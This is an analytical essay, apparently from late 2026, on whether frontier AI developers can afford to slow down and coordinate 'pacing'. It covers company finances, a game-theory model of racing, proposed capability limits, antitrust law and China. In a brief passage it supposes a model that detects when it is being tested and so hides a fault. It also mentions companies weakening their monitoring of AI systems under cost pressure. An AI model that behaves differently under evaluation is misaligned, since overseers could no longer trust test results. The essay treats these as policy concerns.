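Too much else happened on the same day to conclude that investors reward caution. The index company MSCI added the shares to its global indices at the close, which obliges many funds to buy them. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions speculation about strong November sales and reports of forthcoming research on encryption. The delay wasn't entirely new either, since the October prospectus had already disclosed one.

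The price better supports the more modest claim that investors did not punish a delay of about six weeks. This makes sense, because a model that hadn't started pretraining wouldn't have earned anything for months. Existing investors had said in September that slower releases wouldn't hurt near-term earnings while demand for current models was strong, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. Investors might react very differently if Anthropic withheld a finished model for six months while OpenAI sold a better one.

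### If growth slows

Growth has already slowed at both leading companies. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter and rose 47% in the third, and OpenAI's has barely changed since September.

If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing and stayed at the third-quarter rate, the company would have about $234 billion left after partner fees and marketing between October 2026 and the end of 2030. Its $249 billion of cash would bring the total to $483 billion. It has $447.5 billion of commitments, and staff and other costs would add perhaps $39 billion if they stayed at their recent level. Anthropic would therefore run out of money at about the end of 2030, though it could last longer by ending the SpaceXAI contract.

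Anthropic could pay for safety research and for delays of several months even if it stopped growing. Six weeks of its commitments for the coming year come to about $8 billion, and about two-thirds of its compute goes to research and training. If all the compute for research and training sat idle for six weeks, Anthropic would waste about $5.4 billion, or 2% of its cash. A delay long enough to lose customers could cost far more.

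OpenAI has less financial room. It is trying to raise $20 billion, which would bring its funds to about $150 billion. If it spent the $750 billion evenly and put all its current revenue toward compute, those funds would last about 14 months. But the spending will probably start lower, and suppliers may agree to wait for payment. OpenAI could still afford its present safety work, but a long delay would probably require new capital or smaller contracts. Google and Meta could pay for both from advertising revenue.

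A company that has money may still not spend it on safety. OpenAI's managers refused the superalignment team's requests for chips while investors were eager to fund the company. A company under pressure to restore growth would find such requests even easier to refuse.

### If prices fall faster than costs

Prices are already falling, but so are developers' costs. Anthropic says a task costs customers about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, partly because the price is lower and partly because the model is more efficient. It also says it preserved its margins. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut them further.

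Competition could push prices down before engineers can reduce costs. For every $100 of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, inference cost about $15 and partner fees and marketing about $19, which left $66 for training, research and everything else. If prices halved, the same usage would bring in $50. Inference would still cost $15, and fees and marketing might fall to $9.50. That would leave $25.50, 61% less than before, and usage would have to reach 2.6 times its earlier level to restore the $66.

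If prices fell, safeguards that run alongside a model would become harder to pay for. If these safeguards added 20% to the cost of inference, the proportion OpenAI reported for its monitoring, the extra $3 would take about 5% of the money left for training and research at current prices, and 12% after prices halved. A company under this pressure might weaken its monitoring long before it dismissed a safety researcher.

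Anthropic is more exposed to this than to slow growth because nearly all its income comes from its models. Some of that income may come from developers distilling Claude. Anthropic has tried to limit distillation, but its November filing doesn't include the amount of revenue involved. Its cash would still cover safety work and a short delay. OpenAI has the same weakness and a smaller margin for error, since advertising provides only about 6% of its revenue. Google is the safest, because its own chips lower its costs and it could sell Gemini at a loss for years. Meta could do the same, but it would have to buy more of its chips.

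### If capital dries up

Investors became more nervous this autumn. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reported that OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, then settled for $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Its missed revenue target then sent AI shares down around the world on 4 December. Anthropic's shares rose to $126 the same day, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), so investors still distinguish between the two companies.

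Anthropic raised its money just before this strain and could pay the next year's commitments more than three times over without selling more shares. Its weak point is its suppliers, many of which borrow to buy the chips it will use. Anthropic warns that if they can't find funding, it may not get all the computing capacity it has ordered. In one $63 billion arrangement, banks and the investment company Blackstone finance a new company that buys equipment and leases it to Anthropic. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic can't pay, up to about $43 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, points out that such guarantees protect individual lenders but concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

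A credit crisis could therefore leave Anthropic with plenty of cash but too few chips. It could still afford safety researchers and a delay, and the shortage might force a delay anyway. But safety teams would compete with paying customers for chips. OpenAI's $130 billion would fund its current safety work for some time, but its larger plans depend much more on outside money. Google and Meta would again be safest, though Google could lose sales and the value of its investment if Anthropic ran into trouble.

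xAI has some protection too, since SpaceX raised $85.7 billion from its own listing in June. Safe Superintelligence has the least. It has no product to sell, so if investors stopped paying, it would have to drop its plan to avoid commercial pressure or give up its research.

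## Slowing down, alone or together

Anthropic has enough money to wait several months, and Google and Meta could wait longer. But a company that slows down can't make its rivals slow down too, so whether a slowdown makes anyone safer depends partly on what those rivals do.

### Four ways to slow down

A halt stops all training of stronger models until someone with the authority to lift it does. A delay moves one training run or release to a later date, and then the developer continues at its old pace. A speed limit slows the rate of improvement while it is in force. A capability limit lets developers go as fast as they like up to a set level, then holds them there until they meet a condition, such as finding a better way to monitor their models.

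Suppose Halden, the invented developer, has a model that scores 170 on Epoch's index and normally gains 20 points a year.

| Restraint | Halden's score after two years |
|---|---|
| None | 210 |
| Six-week delay | About 208 |
| Speed limit of 10 points a year | 190 |
| Capability limit of 185 | 185, reached after nine months |
| Halt | 170 |

The six-week delay hardly changes Halden's final position, so its value depends on what the company learns or repairs in that time. The other measures leave Halden 20 to 40 points behind a rival that ignores them, so they are much harder to adopt alone.

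In his September essay, Amodei says pacing means that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. He says it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. A delay, a speed limit or a capability limit could each fit this description.

### When rivals would hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Each firm in their model chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, a race at full speed, and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g that is slower than full speed.

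There is no danger while the better of the two models is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, whichever firm caused it. A pause doesn't remove this danger immediately, because the existing model remains above the threshold until safety catches up.

Until a disaster happens, a firm earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

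where A is its own capability and B its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two level firms on the threshold rise with it at speed g. If one is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides when to wait for it. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm can improve on by changing only its own. With λ for the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while the frontier is above the threshold, the theorem gives these regions:

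- Only racing: λ is below (1 − g)(α − β).
- Both racing and pacing: λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.
- Only pacing: λ is above (1 − g)α.

These results cover strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the current threshold. If the hazard grows as the frontier moves further ahead of safety, λ is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

If time is measured in years and the safety speed is 0.5, with α = 0.10 and β = 0.05, a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 5%. The lower cutoff is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and the upper cutoff is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05.

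The lower cutoff comes from comparing what two level firms earn by pacing together and by racing together. If both start on the threshold with a profit rate of 1 and discount the future at a rate r, the present value of each firm's profits is:

- Pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- Racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

With a discount rate of 0.10, joint pacing is worth 13.3. Joint racing is worth 16.7 if the hazard is 0.01, 13.3 if it is 0.025, and 11.1 if it is 0.04. Joint pacing is therefore better when the chance of disaster is above about 2.5% a year. The discount rate changes the values but not this threshold.

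The cutoff for slowing down alone is higher because a firm loses more that way. When both firms slow down, each gives up some progress but is also hurt less by its rival's progress. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the full value of the progress it gives up, which in this example is twice the net loss when both slow down. Between 2.5% and 5% a year, both firms would be better off pacing together, yet each would race if it expected the other to.

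Fudenberg and Koh give an example with different numbers, in which a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit rate by racing immediately, and 0.3396 by pacing until its rival catches up. Slowing down is therefore a mistake for the leader, although it reduces earnings by only 1.5%.

A public promise or an agreement could help most in this middle region, because a firm only needs good reason to expect that its rival will pace too. The firms could also support pacing by threatening to race forever once either of them stops pacing. Below the lower cutoff, this threat would not deter either firm, because both prefer to race anyway.

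AI companies' profits may respond to progress much more strongly than in the example. If α and β were ten times as large, both cutoffs would be ten times as high, and the firms would prefer pacing together only if the chance of disaster were at least about 22% a year. Self-interest is therefore less reliable as a reason for firms to slow down during a boom. But the model includes only lost profits, and executives who also cared about the victims of a disaster would hold back at lower risks.

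Faster safety research makes restraint more attractive. If safety advances at 0.8 of full speed, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.01 and 0.02, since a firm gives up less by staying with the threshold. But pacing has to begin early enough. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, the leader races forever even under the pacing strategy, because safety would take too long to catch up.

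The model has only two companies, and neither can speed up safety research by spending more on it. In Gan's model, which includes that spending and a third company, a company that holds back lowers the danger but loses nearly all its chance of winning. I find Fudenberg and Koh more useful for explaining why companies that all say they want to slow down might still not do so.

### Progress that rivals can't see

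A company can respond to a rival's progress only after learning of it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which only the developer knows how capable the model is. If the safe speed is half of full speed, a firm that secretly races throughout a six-month lag gains extra capability equal to three months of work at full speed. Its rival can start racing once the model is deployed, but can't undo that lead.

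For hazards between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With a discount rate of 0.10 and the earlier numbers, their formula gives these limits:

| Yearly hazard | Longest lag that still allows pacing | The same case with every rate ten times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.026 | 6 months | 20 days |
| 0.030 | 2.9 years | 3.5 months |
| 0.040 | 11.3 years | 13.5 months |

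The right-hand column also multiplies the hazard and the discount rate by ten, so it describes a more dangerous and less patient industry. Anthropic kept Mythos from general users for about four months this year. Holding a model back that long would hardly matter in the slower example, but it could be enough to break a pact in the faster one.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models. This gives companies a selfish reason to accept evaluators, since a firm that wants its rival to pace benefits from proving that it is pacing too. But the evaluator has to be free to tell outsiders what it finds, because the rival learns nothing from reports that go only to the company's management.

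### From a letter to an accord

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, its 1,386 signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. The request is modest because it leaves open when to use those tools to slow development, but it is notable because the signatories' employers profit from speed.

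In early September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. It presented the framework as a stopgap, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed these steps, not necessarily in strict order:

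- Embedded evaluators: outsiders inside every frontier company check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

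Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported the idea, so the heads of four competing developers had endorsed it within a short time. But endorsing it requires little of them, and the evaluators are the only part Anthropic committed to on its own.

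On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the Associated Press reported. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It could make companies' safety practices easier to compare, but it sets no common pace for development. Altman sees its promise to establish shared standards as an opening for talks about limits.

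### What six weeks are worth

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying its next pretraining run until January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. WPXI reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Scripps News described the announcement as a pause in releasing advanced models, but Rojas notes that the current models remain on sale.

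A company with a three-month lead, or about 13 weeks, would lose 46% of it by standing still for six:

6 ÷ 13 = 0.46

A six-week delay would leave seven weeks of the lead. Against Chinese developers six to 12 months behind, the same delay would use up between 12% and 23% of the lead. But OpenAI is already level with Anthropic, so a full six-week setback would put Anthropic six weeks behind OpenAI, or a little under three points at the recent pace of Epoch's record scores.

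Anthropic could be giving up less than it appears to. Pretraining is only one stage of development, and Anthropic could use the chips in the meantime to prepare experiments or improve its existing models. It also expects to receive the last of its SpaceXAI capacity in December, so a January start might suit it for reasons unrelated to safety. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the earlier schedule, which an embedded evaluator could check.

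Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model in research on its successors is an experimental speed limit. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier," according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. If the new model would make research m times as fast as the old one, the time lost, measured at the new pace, is

14 × (1 − 1/m) days

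This comes to 2.3 days for a model that speeds up research by 20%, seven days for one that doubles the pace, and 12.6 days for one that increases it tenfold. The rule is therefore barely restrictive now but becomes more so if recursive self-improvement takes off, which is a sensible design. It would also limit developers to about 26 such generations a year, as long as each one had to help build the next. Even so, two weeks may be far too short to discover a hidden fault in a model that can detect when it is being tested.

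Neither measure comes close to the delay Amodei says is needed. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. Six weeks is about an eighth of a year. He presents the November measures as first steps, so it would be unfair to judge them as a complete plan, but they add little time by themselves.

The delay also seems at odds with October's prospectus, which Mowshowitz read as playing down how much money Anthropic would give up for safety, and it is hard to reconcile with the company's reasons for dropping its promise to pause alone.

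I think both positions can be sincere. Anthropic is willing to slow down alone for weeks, while it can stay near the frontier, but unwilling to promise that it would do so for long enough to fall behind. This is reassuring for investors, but it means that people relying on Anthropic to stop in an emergency are relying on a company that is most willing to act alone when stopping would least hurt its competitive position.

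### OpenAI's limit without a number

OpenAI has proposed a capability limit for the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by loss, the logarithm of perplexity. He wants them to agree on a first limit and what they must achieve before exceeding it, and then on a series of further limits. He thinks a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring would be a suitable condition, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

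Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased model is near 0.73, so the company may not be far from that range. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

Loss is an attractive measure for this purpose because it reflects both compute and improvements in efficiency, which let a developer get a better model from the same chips. Restricting compute alone would miss those improvements. Loss is also available before a developer begins months of post-training, so a limit could stop a dangerous project early.

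However, a limit on loss alone would have missed most of the progress of the past few years. Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 from almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models became far more useful in between, mostly through post-training and reasoning. OpenAI could have built nearly all of those models under a limit set just below GPT-4's loss.

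Loss is also hard to compare between companies, partly because it depends on how each model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, with a total surprise of 760. The one that splits the document into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.76 per token, while the one that splits it into 800 longer tokens has a loss of 0.95. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but companies also use different test data. OpenAI's test set comes from its own internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), so a rival can't simply run the same test.

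Pachocki acknowledges most of these problems and wants other measurements alongside loss. thezvi suggests that companies begin by publishing how their own models have changed, even if nobody can yet compare companies. He writes that Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities but hasn't named a concrete measure. A shared limit would probably need both loss and capability tests, since loss can reveal a jump before release and capability tests can catch what post-training adds.

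Altman and Greg Brockman took up the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people," along with proof of adequate safeguards at each new threshold. They argue that alignment alone isn't enough, because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also complain that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

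Fudenberg and Koh describe this problem, and OpenAI's decision to publish its own figures is a real step towards solving it. The safeguards it published on 18 November are more detailed, but they cover only how OpenAI runs its models and don't limit how capable those models become.

Google has kept releasing Gemini 4 models. These releases don't prove that it is racing, because a cheaper model such as Gemini 4 Neon can come out without advancing the frontier. But Google has not publicly matched Anthropic's delay or published comparable figures for loss. Rivals can therefore infer little about what Google will do from Hassabis's support for pacing.

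### How the proposals compare

In his November essay, Amodei also outlines a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Pacing would let authorities block a model that reached certain capability thresholds without matching progress on safety and security. He wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to carry out mandatory tests. The federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with it wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

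| Proposal | Enforcement | Measure of progress | Who it covers | Antitrust risk | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | US government support sought | Tools still to be developed | An international effort | Low if governments lead | Would need to join for worldwide pacing |
| Amodei's plan, September | Evaluators first, governments later | No fixed measure | Democracies first, then other countries | High for limits that companies agree among themselves | Talks, plus export controls |
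| White House Accord, September | Voluntary | No common limit on pace | Six American companies | Low, since it sets no common pace | No Chinese company signed |
| Anthropic's measures, November | Anthropic itself | Days and weeks | Anthropic | Very low | No Chinese action required |
| Amodei's outline for a law, November | Government, with licensed testers | Capability thresholds | Frontier developers under US law | Low if the law sets the limits | Export controls |
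| OpenAI's limits, November | Unspecified | Loss, plus other tests | Frontier developers that agree | High without government backing | Chinese developers would have to accept the measure |

A law is the only option here that could bind an unwilling American company, but it is also the furthest from taking effect because Trump opposes new limits. Lotz reports, however, that calls for restrictions are growing and that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. Even if Congress passes a law, Mowshowitz worries about enforcement. In his reply to the essay, he asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough, since a determined company could satisfy the wording of the law without being careful.

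### Competition law

Amodei admits that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will require government support. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to launch better models less often, they would be agreeing to compete less on quality, and their customers could reasonably object.

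Good intentions are a weak defence to an antitrust charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that an argument against competition itself should be made to Congress. Courts have good reason to be suspicious, because an agreement to go slowly can serve the companies that make it at everyone else's expense. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting guilt.

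Companies have some lawful ways to slow down. Each can decide to do so by itself, as Anthropic did, and rivals can lobby together for a law that binds them all. Congress could also exempt a narrow kind of safety agreement from antitrust law, ideally with a regulator to approve each one. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium doesn't strictly need an agreement, because each firm watches the frontier and responds. Courts generally allow competitors to behave alike if they reached their decisions separately.

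Developers watching one another can cause trouble if they start exchanging confidential plans. It would be safer for an independent body to publish the same limited facts about every developer, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold. This would shorten the lag that makes pacing fragile without revealing product schedules to competitors.

### China

An agreement among American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue. If the Americans are seven months ahead and halve their pace while the Chinese keep theirs, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 14 months. In those 14 months the Americans make progress that would normally take seven, so the slowdown gives them seven extra months for safety work, well short of Amodei's year or two.

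The United States may be able to slow down more than its lead in months implies. Chinese developers distill American models and copy published methods, so they might slow down too if there were less to copy. Mowshowitz also doubts that China would push the frontier far by itself.

Amodei wants to extend America's lead over China with tighter export controls and use some of that lead for safety, and he also wants to seek China's cooperation. Mowshowitz lists three chip bills that Amodei supports. The controls make it less risky for the United States to slow down. They also give China a reason to suspect that safety is a pretext for holding it back, though they might equally give China something to bargain for. The incident hotline that the two governments agreed to in September is a realistic start because it doesn't require either country to slow down.

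Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, both countries could face enough danger to prefer pacing and still race because each expects the other to. Secrecy would make such a race much harder to escape than one among American companies, because neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators work inside its leading laboratories.

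### Objections to pacing

Critics including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits, as Fudenberg and Koh note. The risk depends on the form of restraint. Expensive tests for every model would favour large companies. A speed limit that applied equally to everyone would preserve the existing order, because nobody could overtake the leader. A capability limit would let others catch up, because the leader would reach it first and have to wait.

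Thresholds high enough to exempt small developers would remove much, but not all, of the problem for new companies. If only today's leaders were near the limit, and all of them developed better models more slowly, they could earn more from their existing models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace themselves because it raises their own expected profits, and the model doesn't cover what customers pay.

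Some people suspect that companies call for pacing when they are losing. That is a weak explanation for Anthropic's delay, since the company was tied for first place when it announced it, though a shortage of chips remains a possible reason. The suspicion fits OpenAI better, because it proposed limits soon after GPT-6.2's poor reception. But OpenAI also gave competitors information that developers usually guard closely, a step that Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* calls unusual. It isn't yet clear which company a limit on loss would hurt most, since the others haven't published their figures. The suspicion would be much harder to defend if OpenAI proposed a limit that its own next model would reach before anyone else's.

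Another objection is that a careful company's delay only helps its rivals. This is true in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model if the rivals are committed to racing. But a company doesn't know in advance whether they are, and it can find out by delaying briefly, without losing very much. Anthropic might lose some sales and its share of first place by delaying six weeks. If OpenAI or Google responds with its own delay, Anthropic will have good reason to go further. If neither does by the spring, Anthropic will have learned that its example alone isn't enough to make them slow down.

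From the opposite side, the education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point for now, because a limit that can rise, with no starting level and nobody to enforce it, doesn't prevent any company from training any model. OpenAI's best reply is that developers need a common measure before they can argue about a number, and that they can't know today how much capability future safeguards will make safe. That justifies leaving the later limits open, but not leaving the first one blank for long, since OpenAI's own chief scientist expects unknown abilities to appear only a few hundredths below its latest internal model.
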